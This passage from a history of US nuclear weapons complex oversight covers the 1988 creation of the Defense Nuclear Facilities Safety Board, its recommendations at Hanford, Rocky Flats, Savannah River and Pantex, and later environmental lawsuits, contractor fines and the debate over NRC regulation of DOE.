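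Meanwhile, Herrington had set up his own advisory committee. GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1988) applied the test to it and found that it failed on the same two elements. The Secretary appointed its 12 members, DOE paid for it, and the committee had to coordinate any new inquiry with him first. He could also reject its advice without giving a reason.

### Production against safety

DOE and the Defense Department argued for a weaker board before the Senate Armed Services Committee, which had jurisdiction over the weapons complex. Their most urgent argument concerned tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that increases the force of a nuclear explosion. Tritium decays by about 5 per cent a year, so the supply in weapons must be replenished regularly. Savannah River was the country's only source, and its reactors were already running at reduced power. Supporters of the complex said the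 United States would be "unilaterally disarming" if it could not replace what decayed.

The committee also argued, with good reason, that money spent patching obsolete plants would not be available to replace them. The plants were so run-down that an inspector could have kept finding faults indefinitely. The committee read Glenn's bill as giving a small accidental release the same weight as a disaster like Chernobyl. It feared that opponents of nuclear weapons would sue to make the board pursue every minor risk, and it wanted the board to concentrate on serious ones.

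The committee also distinguished DOE's environmental record, which it admitted was terrible, from its safety record, which some witnesses called "excellent" on measures such as injuries and radiation exposure. GAO had credited DOE with a historically good record on both measures. But these figures mostly reflect frequent, small harms, and they could not have shown that the Savannah River reactors had too little emergency cooling. The distinction was also hard to apply. At one uranium plant in Ohio, DOE had spent a decade spreading about 50,000 gallons of contaminated waste oil on the ground and tilling it in. The state's attorney general treated this as evidence of how DOE handled danger generally.

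Evidence of harm to workers was limited and disputed. DOE's own studies found higher risks of death from cancer and other diseases in 12 groups of its radiation workers. Some witnesses distrusted the research because DOE, which had a stake in the results, controlled most of it.

Glenn, Dicks and their allies based their argument on the complex's long history of ignoring advice, including the safeguards committee's call for containment at N Reactor. They also cited the Trumble report of 1966, which called for major safety reforms and which the agencies kept from the public for 21 years. One member of Congress quoted a constituent who compared self-regulation to "Dracula guarding the blood bank", and members wanted a body with "real teeth".

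DOE's under secretary, Joseph Salgado, replied that publicity would be enough. He said a Secretary who had to answer the board in public could no longer ignore advice as his predecessors had. Glenn was not convinced, because much of what the board and DOE would discuss was classified. His argument was stronger, since secrecy had helped the AEC ignore the warning about N Reactor. But the committee was right that the bill set a low threshold for involving the President. The test was whether the board thought a problem had "actual or potential" effects on public health and safety, and almost anything a safety board examined could meet that test.

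The tritium argument is harder to judge fairly in hindsight. Arms reductions soon let the government recycle tritium from retired warheads, so it had no immediate need to make more. But in the autumn of 1987 the missile treaty was still unsigned, and nobody could have planned on reductions of that size.

### Why DOE accepted a board

In March 1987 DOE officials still thought outside oversight unnecessary, but by June they had endorsed it. That spring Salgado also announced that DOE would accept outside regulation of waste that was both radioactive and chemically hazardous. The announcement came five days after Glenn introduced his bill and took Congress "by complete surprise", the newsletter ExchangeMonitor (1987) reported. The bill cannot have been the whole reason for DOE's decision, because officials had agreed on the change in late March.

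The main reason for accepting a board was money. DOE wanted to rebuild the weapons complex, and Peach had given Congress rough estimates of the cost. Keeping N Reactor running beyond 2000 could cost as much as $1.2 billion, repairing an unfinished plutonium building at Rocky Flats in Colorado could cost about $450 million, and a new production reactor could cost billions. Only Congress could provide this money, and its members were hearing from voters who no longer trusted DOE.

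DOE depended directly on the congressional appropriations committees, as the case of N Reactor shows. For the 1988 budget, the House committee provided money to operate the reactor and the Senate committee provided none. DOE told GAO that the restart depended on how the two chambers settled the difference.

Offenhauer describes public confidence as indispensable to DOE's plans. A board that was obviously under the Secretary's control would not have reassured the public, so DOE needed one with real independence but no power to overrule him. The other bills probably also helped persuade DOE, because an advisory board was much easier to accept than an administrator who could suspend operations. Officials may also have sincerely believed that outside advice would improve safety, but this alone would not explain why they changed their minds so quickly.

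### What the 1988 law gave and withheld

The Armed Services Committee finished rewriting Glenn's proposal in November 1987. The revised version passed some months later as part of the annual defence bill, which Reagan signed on 29 September 1988. The law kept Glenn's basic design but removed most of the means of forcing DOE to act.

| Question | Glenn's bill | The 1988 law |
|---|---|---|
| How many members? | Three | Five |
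| Who decides if DOE rejects important advice as infeasible? | The President | The Secretary of Energy, who must explain the decision to Congress; the President decides only if the threat is "imminent or severe" |
| What if DOE lacks the money? | The facility closes unless the President requests funds | The Secretary reports to the President and Congress |
| Must the board consider cost? | Critics read the bill as letting it ignore cost | Yes, along with technical feasibility |

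The last change was important. Peach had wanted the board to judge safety and leave DOE to weigh the other considerations. The law instead required the Board to weigh some of them itself before it gave any advice, so Congress and the public would see a recommendation that already allowed for cost. But this also made it harder for DOE to dismiss the Board as unrealistic.

The law made "adequate protection" of public health and safety the Board's goal. The committee took this standard from the NRC's rules for commercial plants, where it means reasonable assurance of safety rather than no risk at all. DOE's plants therefore had to meet the same general level of safety as commercial ones, although the detailed requirements could differ.

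The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Board Enabling Legislation* shows how Congress protected the Board's independence. The President appoints the members with the Senate's consent, no more than three may belong to one party, and none may have a significant financial relationship with DOE or its contractors. The Board chooses what to investigate and can demand evidence. The Secretary of Energy must answer its recommendations in public unless the material is secret.

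The same law gave the Board no power to set binding standards, fine a contractor or stop a plant. It states that nothing the Board does, or fails to do, may delay construction of a new facility. The Board has no jurisdiction over the safety of the weapons themselves, the naval reactors programme or the transport of nuclear materials. Most of the clean-up of old waste stayed with environmental regulators. The Secretary must give the Board ready access to sites, staff and information, but a contractor must do so only as far as its contract provides for it or the contractor agrees.

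The law met GAO's test fairly well, and GAO later noted that it included many of the features GAO had recommended. DOE had to respond to the Board, as Peach had asked in October 1987, though Glenn had wanted more.

Glenn called the law "a scaled-down version of my proposal" and kept trying to strengthen it. His next bill, from July 1989, would have changed the Board's functions and, like his 1987 bill, applied federal workplace safety law to some DOE facilities. To reassure Glenn and others who thought the Board too weak, Congress had already required a review of its work after five years.

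On 30 September 1988, the day after Reagan signed the law, Glenn co-chaired a hearing that released a 1985 memo from Du Pont, the contractor at Savannah River. The memo gave the public its first details of 30 serious accidents at the site's reactors. Over the last three months of Reagan's presidency, the New York Times published 85 articles on the weapons complex, 39 of them on its front page. This attention came too late to affect the bargain over the Board's powers, and the Board did not begin work until October 1989.

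## 1989 to 2000: How the board worked and what it changed

The Board's five members took office in October 1989 and worked for the first three months from two rooms in the basement of a DOE building. They visited Savannah River within two weeks, before hiring any staff. The chairman, John Conway, had run the staff of the congressional committee that oversaw the AEC. He later said that all five members had worked in the AEC or Rickover's naval programme. One of them was John Crawford, whose 1981 panel had found DOE lagging behind the commercial industry.

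This background gave the members expertise, but they came from the same small field as the people they oversaw. Offenhauer describes a similar problem with hiring, because most nuclear experts had some connection to DOE or its contractors. The Board had to give up a consultant on Hanford's waste tanks when it learned that a DOE contractor would also be using him. In the Board's first year, about 56 per cent of its spending went on contracts. In November 1990 Congress let the Board pay scientists and engineers above the normal civil service rates, as the NRC could, but a month later the Board still had only 10 permanent technical staff. The staff eventually grew to about 100, including some 60 technical experts.

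### The Board's powers

Under the law as amended, members of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board serve five-year terms. Congress staggered the first terms so one would end each year. A member may stay on after a term ends until a successor takes office. The Board needs three members for a quorum, although fewer may hold hearings.

The law gave the Board several ways of finding things out:

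- It could hold hearings and issue subpoenas for witnesses and evidence. A federal court could punish anyone who disobeyed the court's order to comply.
- It could have access to whatever sites, staff and information it considered necessary. This included information about weapons, even though the safety of the weapons themselves was outside its remit.
- It could require the Secretary of Energy to report on a subject, and this requirement was binding even when the information was secret.
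- It had to review the design of each new defence nuclear facility before construction began, and then monitor the construction.
- It could station its own staff at any of the facilities.

The Board had binding powers to obtain information, but it could only advise on safety and could not fine anyone or order work to stop. It did not use its subpoena power, because DOE supplied what it asked for. Conway said in 1991 that the Board was getting "any and all information" promptly.

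The Board's job was to protect "public health and safety", but the law left open whether the public included workers at the plants. Conway decided from the start that it did.

### How a recommendation worked

The Board could give advice informally, and often did. A formal recommendation required a majority of the members to find that it was necessary to protect health and safety. The law had no draft stage at the time, so the Secretary had no formal right to comment before the Board sent the finished text. The law then set out these steps:

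1. Publication: once the Secretary has the recommendation, the Board promptly publishes it in the *Federal Register*, the government's journal of official notices. The public has 30 days to comment.
2. Reply: within 45 days of publication, the Secretary must accept or reject the recommendation, in whole or in part, and describe what DOE will do. The Board may allow up to 45 more days. The Secretary publishes the reply, and the public has another 30 days to comment.
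3. Rejection: if the Secretary rejects any part, the Board must reaffirm or revise its recommendation. The law sets no time limit for this. The Secretary then has 30 days to make a final decision, and must publish it with reasons and report it to Congress.
4. Implementation plan: within 90 days of publishing the final decision, the Secretary must send the Board a plan for everything DOE has accepted. The Secretary can take 45 more days by explaining the delay to the Board and Congress.
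5. Completion: DOE must carry out the plan within a year or tell Congress why it has not and when it will finish.

If the Secretary accepted a recommendation straight away, DOE had up to 135 days from publication to produce a plan, or 225 days with both extensions. Even with the extensions, it was supposed to finish the work within about 20 months of publication. But the law set no penalty for missing these dates, and DOE's main obligation was to explain itself to Congress.

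The Secretary could also accept a recommendation and later decide that carrying it out was impracticable. If the reason was the budget or the need to supply enough weapons, the Secretary had to report the decision to the President and Congress.

If the Board found an "imminent or severe threat" to public health and safety, it would send its recommendation to the Secretary of Energy and the President at the same time, with a copy to the Secretary of Defense. The Secretary of Energy would advise the President, who would decide whether to accept the recommendation and then promptly notify Congress of the decision and the reasons for it. The law set no deadline for the decision, and the Board could not stop the work itself, so even in an emergency it had to rely on the President to act quickly.

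### Recommendation 94-1: leftover plutonium

Recommendation 94-1 shows how this process worked on a large problem. When weapons production stopped in the late 1980s, DOE expected it to resume soon, so workers left plutonium in pipes, tanks and plastic packaging not designed for long storage. Then the Cold War ended, and most of the plants never restarted. By the mid-1990s, the complex held roughly 20,000 kilograms of plutonium that DOE had extracted from reactor fuel but not made into weapon parts. About 2,100 metric tons of used reactor fuel was also corroding in pools of water.

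These materials were becoming more dangerous with time. Decomposing plastic gave off hydrogen, which built up pressure inside storage drums. Davis Hurt, an engineer on the Board's staff, described a recent near miss in which an operator had drained plutonium solution into bottles and stood them side by side. A little more solution could have set off a criticality accident, an uncontrolled nuclear chain reaction. DOE did not at first agree that all these problems were severe or urgent.

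The Board's staff published a report on plutonium storage on 14 April 1994, and the Board issued the recommendation on 26 May. The Board asked DOE to put the most dangerous materials into safer forms within two to three years, and to bring all stored plutonium metal and oxide up to DOE's own standard in about eight years. Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary accepted the recommendation in late August. The law normally allowed 90 days for a plan, but DOE took about six months, until February 1995, to produce an acceptable one.

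The Board held four public meetings that year to follow up on the plan. By January 2000 it could report that DOE had dealt with most of the immediate dangers. DOE had repackaged plutonium that was touching plastic and had begun turning unstable solutions into solids. It had done less well with problems that needed longer planning.

The used fuel at Hanford was the most serious of these. It lay in two ageing basins a few hundred yards from the Columbia River, and one had already leaked. DOE had closed the plant that could have processed the fuel and had not worked out where the fuel would go instead. DOE's new plan was to remove the fuel between 1997 and 1999, but the Board wrote in 2000 that progress had only "seemed adequate for a time".

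The work was still unfinished on 14 January 2000, more than five and a half years after the original recommendation, when the Board issued a follow-up, Recommendation 2000-1, pressing DOE to set priorities for what remained. The one-year deadline had never been realistic, since the Board itself had proposed a schedule of about eight years. For work on this scale, the deadline in practice required DOE to keep explaining the delay, not to finish within a year.

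### Savannah River: restarting a reactor

The Board assumed in its early work that weapons production would resume. DOE was preparing to restart Savannah River's K reactor, which dated from the early 1950s, to make tritium. In its first recommendation, on 22 February 1990, the Board asked DOE to decide what the reactor's operators needed to know, compare this with the NRC's requirements, and test the operators orally and in writing.

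Board members, staff and consultants spent more than 300 hours watching the crews at work or in a simulator. Herbert Kouts, a physicist on the Board, recalled that employees had at first asked, "Why are you people bothering us?" By December 1991 he found them enthusiastic about the changes, and Crawford thought their discipline was approaching that of a naval crew. The Board was judging a programme it had pushed for, but it based its judgements on a good deal of direct observation.

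On 13 December 1991 the Secretary of Energy, James Watkins, announced that the reactor would restart at 30 per cent of its historical full power. Six days later the Board agreed that this level, 720 megawatts, was acceptable if DOE completed a list of improvements, but advised against going much higher without better evidence that the emergency cooling would work. The NRC could write a similar limit into a binding licence for a commercial reactor such as WNP-2, whereas the limit at Savannah River depended on Watkins, who had chosen it before the Board issued its advice.

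The reactor ran briefly in 1992 and never again, so nobody learned how well the improvements would hold up in regular operation. Other Savannah River facilities did not apply the lesson about training on their own, and Crawford later complained that the Board had repeatedly needed to send its own people to check operator training there.

### Rocky Flats: a temporary veto

DOE stopped making plutonium weapon parts at Rocky Flats in 1989 because of safety and environmental problems. In April 1990 it disclosed that about 62 pounds of plutonium had collected in the plant's ventilation ducts. A DOE official said that, even on the most cautious assumptions, a criticality accident was impossible with less than 400 grams. The ducts held about 70 times that amount, although plutonium spread along a duct is much less likely to start a chain reaction than the same amount in one place. In June the Board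 recommended that DOE reduce the amount of plutonium in the ducts before resuming work and change the ducts to prevent further build-up. DOE set up a programme to remove the plutonium, and workers rehearsed the job on a mock-up.

The Board also wanted DOE to check each building thoroughly before reopening it. DOE reviewed the first one, a chemistry laboratory called Building 559, before it had fixed the known safety problems. In September 1991 the Board told DOE to repeat the review once it had fixed them or was close to doing so.

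That December Congress gave the Board something close to licensing power over one plant, Rocky Flats, which the 1988 law had withheld. DOE could not resume plutonium operations in any building there until the Board was satisfied with DOE's response to three earlier recommendations.

DOE finished its second review of Building 559 in January 1992. The Board considered the review adequate, and DOE authorised work to resume. The Board's new veto may have encouraged DOE to do the review properly, but the Board had demanded it before it had that power. Weapons production ended later that year, which left little chance to see how an advisory board would behave once it had a veto.

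### Hanford: not knowing what was in the tanks

Hanford's 177 underground tanks held more than 50 million gallons of radioactive waste. Senator Glenn had repeatedly asked whether some of the older ones might explode. The Board's experts visited in March 1990 and found no imminent risk of this. But the Board had uncovered another problem through its questions, one it thought potentially more serious. Waste in some of the newer, double-walled tanks was swelling and giving off hydrogen.

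Kouts told senators that the Board's members met on the day they heard about the hydrogen problem, questioned DOE officials the next day and arranged another trip to Hanford. On 27 March the Board recommended continuous monitoring of the older tanks, with alarms and a plan for responding to them, and warned DOE about the hydrogen.

DOE was slower. The Board judged DOE's August plan "insufficiently responsive" and in October issued a second recommendation, which addressed the same problems in more detail. A third followed in July 1993, because DOE still knew too little about what the tanks contained. Conway told Congress that at DOE's pace, the sampling would have taken 100 years. The Board was good at identifying the danger at Hanford but had no direct way to make DOE hurry, and it needed three recommendations in less than three and a half years to keep up the pressure.

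### From written standards to Integrated Safety Management

The Board's second recommendation, on 8 March 1990, asked DOE to identify the safety standards that applied at its most important sites, judge whether they were adequate, and find out whether the sites were following them. The AEC's contractors had treated safety orders as distant goals, and DOE still relied heavily on the judgement of experienced people. The Board thought this reliance was becoming riskier as those people retired.

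DOE submitted five versions of its implementation plan over 51 months before the Board approved one in November 1994. It needed help from the Board's technical director and general counsel to produce the last version. The Board eventually closed the recommendation by transferring the unfinished work to newer ones, so a closed recommendation could still have work outstanding.

In October 1995 the Board issued Recommendation 95-2, which asked DOE to bring its scattered safety programmes together. DOE had separate programmes for protecting the public, workers and the environment. It agreed to combine them in a system called Integrated Safety Management, which has five steps:

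1. Define the work.
2. Analyse its hazards.
3. Put controls in place.
4. Do the work within those controls.
5. Use the results to improve the next job.

These steps made safety part of planning a job instead of leaving it for a separate office to check afterwards. O'Leary began with 10 facilities. One of her successors, Bill Richardson, wanted the system in every facility by September 2000.

The most concrete change was a set of agreements between DOE and its contractors, each setting binding terms for particular work. They addressed the AEC's old failure to get its safety orders into contracts. More than 100 were in place by late 1999. The Board compared them to the NRC's licences, but DOE was still both the customer for the work and the party setting its terms.

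The number of agreements is also weak evidence of how safely people worked. In 2004 the Board warned that the system was not adequately controlling work at Hanford's tanks, where a worker had recently received an excessive radiation dose.

### What resident inspectors added

At first the Board learned about the sites mainly through visits. By June 1992 its staff had made 247 trips to Savannah River, Rocky Flats and Hanford alone. But the Board told DOE in advance when it was coming and what it wanted to discuss, so DOE and its contractors had time to prepare.

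The Board then began stationing engineers at the most important sites, as the NRC did at commercial plants. It started with two at Pantex, the Texas plant where DOE planned to take apart most of about 2,000 surplus weapons a year. Congress had added weapons assembly, dismantling and testing to the Board's responsibilities in December 1991 and raised its staff limit from 100 to 150. The Board later placed engineers at Hanford, Savannah River, Los Alamos and elsewhere.

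These resident inspectors, whom the Board called site representatives, could watch ordinary work instead of prepared presentations. They raised concerns directly with DOE's managers at the site and sent weekly reports to Washington. The Board later began publishing these reports online.

Close observation was useful at Pantex, where the Board found that technicians had too much freedom to improvise when a weapon did not come apart as expected. Plant staff sometimes changed the procedures without consulting the laboratory that had designed the weapon. DOE had intended to call in the designers if a problem arose, but Conway objected that by then it might be too late. DOE agreed to involve the designers in writing the procedures and checking them beforehand. Visiting specialists also worked on these reviews, so the changes were not due to the resident inspectors alone.

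### Complaints about the Board's own secrecy

Congress had created the Board partly to restore public trust, but some people soon complained that the Board itself was too secretive. GAO reviewed its first year and was mostly positive, but objected that the Board settled many issues with DOE in undocumented conversations. After private discussions with the Board, for example, DOE had changed how it checked whether Savannah River's reactors could withstand earthquakes. GAO approved of the change, but warned that the public "would have little more basis for confidence" than when DOE had overseen itself.

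GAO wanted the Board to keep fuller records and adopt written criteria for issuing formal recommendations. The Board agreed to improve its records but resisted the criteria, arguing that informal discussion was the best way to solve technical problems and did not compromise its independence. The Board was probably right that informality saved time, but outsiders could not judge its independence without seeing the agreements it reached informally.

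Two environmental groups had already sued in early 1990, arguing that the Board was a federal agency and had to obey the laws on open meetings and freedom of information. The Board said it was not an agency in that sense. It told senators that the open-meetings law would stop more than two members from talking together without public notice, so the staff would do the real work. A district court agreed with the Board, but the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that both laws applied.

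The groups then challenged a rule that let the Board close its meetings about recommendations. This time the Board won. In July 1992 the appeals court pointed out that the 1988 law made recommendations public only after the Secretary had received them. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1993.

The public could therefore read the advice and the reply but could not watch the members debate what to say. The Board held many other meetings in public, including 15 in 1990 and 1991. Some people were still dissatisfied because the Board refused to discuss whether the country needed a particular weapons plant. At a meeting about the K reactor, one speaker complained that this was the most pressing question and that she had nowhere else to raise it.

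The appeals court also held that the Board was "decision-forcing" rather than "strictly advisory", because it did "considerably more than merely offer advice". The Board could not choose the outcome, but it could make the Secretary take a position by a certain date and defend it in public. The Board had fought to avoid being called an agency, but it later cited this ruling as proof that its powers were strong enough.

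### Why secretaries always said yes

Offenhauer reports that energy secretaries accepted every formal recommendation in full during the Board's first 20 years. One reason was the threat of publicity, because a secretary who rejected a recommendation had to explain to Congress why DOE was turning down well-qualified experts on a matter of public safety. This would have been particularly awkward while DOE was asking Congress for billions of dollars to clean up the complex.

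The Board also avoided unnecessary fights. Conway said it set its early priorities "in concert with the Secretary of Energy", and the law required it to consider cost and feasibility. Many of its recommendations asked for better training, clearer standards or more careful review, which are hard to oppose in principle.

Watkins, a retired admiral and veteran of the nuclear submarine programme, was an especially receptive Secretary who shared much of the Board's outlook. A. J. Eggenberger, the vice chairman, argued in 1992 that recommendations were stronger than regulation, partly because Watkins was "serious about safety". That was a poor argument for an arrangement that had to work under any Secretary. Cooperation continued after Watkins left, but the National Academy of Public Administration's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board Organizational Assessment* (2018) found that a new DOE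 order had hindered the Board's access.

A Secretary could also accept a recommendation at once and leave the difficult questions of money and timing to the implementation plan. For an official who hoped to delay, this was much easier than refusing publicly.

The Board came to rely less on recommendations. It issued 31 before 1995 but only 14 from 1995 to 2002, while its letters requiring DOE to report on a safety issue rose from 17 to 72. The Board found that DOE responded faster to these letters, which the Secretary did not have to accept or reject. So although the Secretary accepted every recommendation, recommendations made up a shrinking share of the Board's formal requests.

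### Accepted but unfinished

In its review of its first five years, the Board said it had no trouble getting information or having its recommendations accepted. It said the problem was DOE's "subsequent inaction and failure to implement recommendations" on time.

The clearest failure concerned DOE's own staff. The Board thought DOE employed too few people who understood the technical work well enough to challenge its contractors, and in June 1993 it recommended that DOE make hiring and keeping such people a priority. It also helped DOE get the legal authority to hire up to 400 technical specialists outside the normal civil service rules, twice as many as before, but it could not make DOE's managers use that authority. In 1996 Crawford concluded that DOE's efforts to attract and keep highly competent scientists and engineers had been unsuccessful.

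It is hard to tell how much safer the Board made the complex. Most of the evidence consists of new procedures and the Board's own accounts, and there is no good comparison of accident risks before and after 1989. The end of weapons production in 1992 complicates the question even more, because shutting down reactors removed the risk of a meltdown regardless of what their operators had learned. The shutdown also left unstable materials behind and forced workers to enter contaminated areas that had been closed for years. Watkins was also making his own reforms, with new inspection teams and an internal nuclear safety office that reported directly to him.

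The Board's influence is easier to see in narrow decisions than in general reforms, which are hard to credit to the Board alone. In 1993, for example, DOE was about to close its last laboratory for experiments on how nuclear chain reactions start, at Los Alamos. The Board objected that the complex needed this knowledge to set safety margins, and persuaded DOE to keep the laboratory open.

The Board did not think that stronger legal powers would solve the delays. It preferred to help DOE plan better and set clearer priorities. In the late 1990s it cost about $17 million a year, far less than the estimated cost of regulation by the NRC. Some members of Congress concluded from the same delays that DOE needed a real regulator.

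## 1984 to 2000: Courts, fines and the abandoned plan for full outside regulation

Environmental law had already brought the weapons complex under regulators with binding powers. The Atomic Energy Act left nuclear safety to DOE, but the plants also produced solvents, acids, mercury and other ordinary industrial waste. In 1976 Congress passed the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, which requires a permit to treat, store or dispose of hazardous waste and lets states run the permit system. DOE maintained that its weapons plants were exempt.

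### Mercury at Oak Ridge

In May 1983 DOE admitted that its Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, which made weapon parts, had released two million pounds of mercury between 1950 and 1977. Two environmental groups, the Legal Environmental Assistance Foundation (LEAF) and the Natural Resources Defense Council, sued DOE.

DOE relied on a clause in the waste law that exempts work under the Atomic Energy Act where the two laws are inconsistent. It argued, among other things, that complying would mean disclosing classified information. While the case was pending, the Department of Justice set out when the laws would conflict, for example if a waste rule required DOE to reveal nuclear secrets or prevented it from doing its authorised work.

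In April 1984 a federal court in Tennessee ruled against DOE in *LEAF v. Hodel*, holding that the waste law applied to Y-12, except to the nuclear materials themselves. The court rejected the argument that secrecy at a working weapons plant justified a general exemption. DOE had regulated all its own waste until then, as GAO told Congress in 1987. After the ruling, it had to follow federal and state rules.

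DOE did not accept until 1987 that the hazardous waste law covered waste that was both radioactive and chemically hazardous, and disputes about particular materials lasted longer. In one such case, summarized in the Environmental Law Reporter as *Sierra Club v. Department of Energy* (1990), a Colorado court held that the law covered wastes stored at Rocky Flats. When hazardous waste is mixed with other waste, the law covers the whole mixture.

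By the mid-1990s outside agencies were issuing permits at Oak Ridge, inspecting its facilities and reviewing its compliance reports, according to the Department of Energy's *Environmental Compliance*. This was full licensing, but it covered only part of the work, and DOE itself still regulated the risk of a nuclear accident.

### The raid on Rocky Flats

On 6 June 1989, agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) raided Rocky Flats to look for evidence of environmental crimes. The plant's contractor, Rockwell International, pleaded guilty in 1992 to ten violations of the hazardous waste and clean water laws and paid an $18.5 million fine. Prosecutors did not charge DOE or any individual.

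DOE could reject advice, but it had to let in agents with a search warrant. Prosecution is still a poor substitute for routine oversight, since it took almost three years to produce a plea and addressed what the contractor had already done.

### Could a state fine the federal government?

Ohio sued DOE in 1986 over the Fernald plant, whose uranium releases had helped start the campaign for a safety board, seeking civil fines for past violations of the waste and water laws. The federal government is immune from such fines unless Congress clearly gives up the immunity, and in *Department of Energy v. Ohio* (1992) the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had not done so. A court could still fine DOE to make it obey an order, but not for past violations, so DOE had little to lose by breaking the rules until a court ordered it to stop.

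Congress responded within six months. The Federal Facility Compliance Act of October 1992 allowed states to fine federal agencies under the hazardous waste law, but left the Supreme Court's ruling on the clean water law in place. Because there was too little capacity to treat mixed radioactive and hazardous waste, the Act gave DOE three years' grace for storing it and required DOE to produce treatment plans for regulators to approve.

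The clean-up was slow even under binding rules. According to GAO's *National Priorities Needed for Meeting Environmental Agreements*, DOE received more than $23 billion for it between 1989 and 1993 but did not finish cleaning up a single major facility, partly because its agreements with the EPA and the states were unrealistic. GAO later found that DOE's clean-up budget requests for 2016 to 2018 were at least $1.5 billion a year below the $8 billion a senior official thought it needed to meet legally enforceable deadlines.

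Work on the Board's recommendations also ran late, so legal force alone would probably not have prevented DOE's delays. But it did make DOE pay more attention to the environmental effects of its work. GAO's *Department of Energy* (1998) concluded that DOE and its predecessors had paid little attention to these effects until the 1984 lawsuit.

### Fines from inside the department

For nuclear safety, Congress chose fines that DOE itself would impose. The Price-Anderson Act has limited liability for nuclear accidents since 1957. Under the act, the government covers a DOE contractor's liability if an accident harms the public, even if the contractor was careless, so contractors have less financial reason to be careful.

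The Price-Anderson Amendments Act of August 1988 kept the protection but let DOE fine contractors for breaking its nuclear safety rules. The maximum was $100,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counted separately. Rockwell's criminal fine was 185 times that maximum.

DOE first needed rules it could enforce. It had long put its safety requirements into internal orders and contracts. DOE's *Nuclear Safety Management* (2018) lists the 1988 amendments among the reasons for its nuclear safety regulations, but DOE did not begin issuing them until 1993.

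The enforcement staff worked for the Secretary of Energy, who was also responsible for getting the weapons work done. DOE wrote the rules, chose which violations to pursue and set the fines.

Conway, the Board's chairman, thought this arrangement was adequate. Offenhauer quotes him telling Congress that DOE in effect "regulates" its contractors, since it can shut down a job or a whole site. He asked why the government should pay a second set of officials to check that the first set was enforcing the rules. One reason may be that an agency can be reluctant to punish contractors whose output it needs, as the AEC was.

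The law also exempted some contractors, most of them universities and other non-profit organisations. These included the University of California, which ran the weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, and AT&T, which ran a third, Sandia, without a fee. The exemption had some justification, because an organisation that earns no profit from a contract would have to pay any fine from other funds and might prefer to give up the work.

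But the weapons laboratories were among the places that most needed enforcement. In 1995 the Board told senators that the laboratories had historically seen commercial-style safety requirements as "undue restraints", and that the record was "replete with examples" of practices below commercial standards. DOE could still publicly cite an exempt contractor for a violation, but it could not collect a fine. In 2005 Congress replaced the exemption, for new contracts, with a cap on non-profit contractors' fines.

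### The Ahearne committee

In February 1994 Representative George Miller of California proposed that the NRC license all new DOE nuclear weapons and research facilities. His bill never left committee, but in January 1995 Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary set up an advisory committee on outside regulation. Its 25 members came from federal and state government, Native American tribes, regulators and industry.

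Both co-chairs had led regulatory agencies, and neither began as a sceptic of regulation. John Ahearne, a former NRC chairman, had already told Congress that the NRC should regulate DOE's defence facilities. Gerard Scannell had headed the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety.

The committee's report, *Improving the regulation of safety at DOE nuclear facilities* (1995), recommended that outside agencies regulate essentially all aspects of safety at DOE's nuclear sites. It called the widespread contamination "clear evidence that self-regulation has failed". Its main arguments were that secrecy had made DOE's conflict of interest worse, and that DOE could not regain public confidence on its own because people had no reason to believe a department that was judging itself.

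The committee wanted the EPA to keep its environmental role and OSHA to protect most workers. It could not agree on who should regulate the safety of the nuclear facilities, so it offered a choice between a more flexible NRC and a larger Board with regulatory powers. DOE would keep the specialised job of preventing nuclear weapons from exploding by accident, and would still need a strong safety system of its own.

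Joseph DiNunno, the Board's representative on the committee, refused to endorse the report as a whole. In *Statement by Joseph J. DiNunno* (1995), he agreed that there was no longer any reason in principle for DOE to regulate its own nuclear work, apart from some facilities that supported the weapons stockpile. But he thought the committee had not shown that the benefits of outside regulation would justify the cost, and he objected to proposals to let states set their own nuclear safety standards and let citizens sue DOE directly.

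His best point was that most of the contamination dated from before 1980. Environmental laws had since restricted what DOE could do, so the old damage was weak evidence of how DOE would behave in 1995. This was a fair criticism of the committee's evidence, but it also supported the committee's conclusion, since DOE's treatment of the environment had changed partly because courts and Congress had stopped letting it regulate itself.

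O'Leary accepted the committee's main conclusion. In a letter to the Board, Grumbly (1996), DOE's acting under secretary, announced a task force to plan the move to outside regulation. That December she chose a ten-year transition:

- Years 1 to 5: the NRC would take over DOE's civilian nuclear energy and research facilities, with a few defence and clean-up facilities.
- Years 6 to 10: the NRC would take over the remaining clean-up facilities, leaving the Board to oversee only weapons work.
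- After year 10: the NRC would regulate everything and absorb the Board's remaining staff.

In March 1997 the NRC voted to support taking on the job it had declined ten years earlier.

### Trial runs without a weapons plant

DOE never sent Congress the bill it had promised. O'Leary's successor, Federico Peña, decided to test the idea first. In November 1997 DOE and the NRC agreed on a pilot programme of "simulated regulation", in which NRC staff would check a site against the NRC's requirements but have no power over it. They would work out what the site needed to change, what that would cost and whether Congress would have to amend the law. The plan in Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1997) was to complete six to ten tests in two years.

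By July 1999 DOE had sent Congress reports on three sites: the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, a radiochemical centre at Oak Ridge and a storage basin for used reactor fuel at Savannah River. GAO had already criticised the choice of sites. None had a reactor, a weapons plant or heavy contamination, which were the main reasons for wanting outside regulation. DOE had chosen sites partly because their contractors were willing, and Berkeley's officials had volunteered because they were very confident of doing well.

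The NRC estimated that regulating Berkeley would take a fifth of one employee's time each year. That estimate was almost no help in predicting the cost of regulating Los Alamos or Hanford.

The two agencies drew different conclusions from the same tests. In *External Regulation of DOE Facilities*, NRC chairman Dicus (1999) gave Congress the agency's view. The NRC had found no significant obstacle to regulating similar civilian facilities, expected the pilot sites to need few changes, and thought DOE's estimates of the transition cost were considerably too high. It preferred to regulate a whole site at once, because the buildings share services such as radiation protection and emergency planning. It expected more difficulty with old contamination, because its rules assumed that an owner would eventually clean up a site enough for unrestricted use.

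The NRC also found that DOE's requirements, "when adhered to", generally provided about as much safety as its own. This suggests that enforcing the existing rules mattered more than writing new ones.

Each agency had an interest in its conclusion, because outside regulation would move authority from DOE to the NRC. But the NRC does not seem to have been eager for the work. Dicus said that the agency, whose staffing was at a 20-year low, was not seeking the job and would need extra money and staff. The tests made a reasonable case for regulating DOE's simpler civilian laboratories but provided no direct evidence about weapons plants.

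### What the cost figures compare

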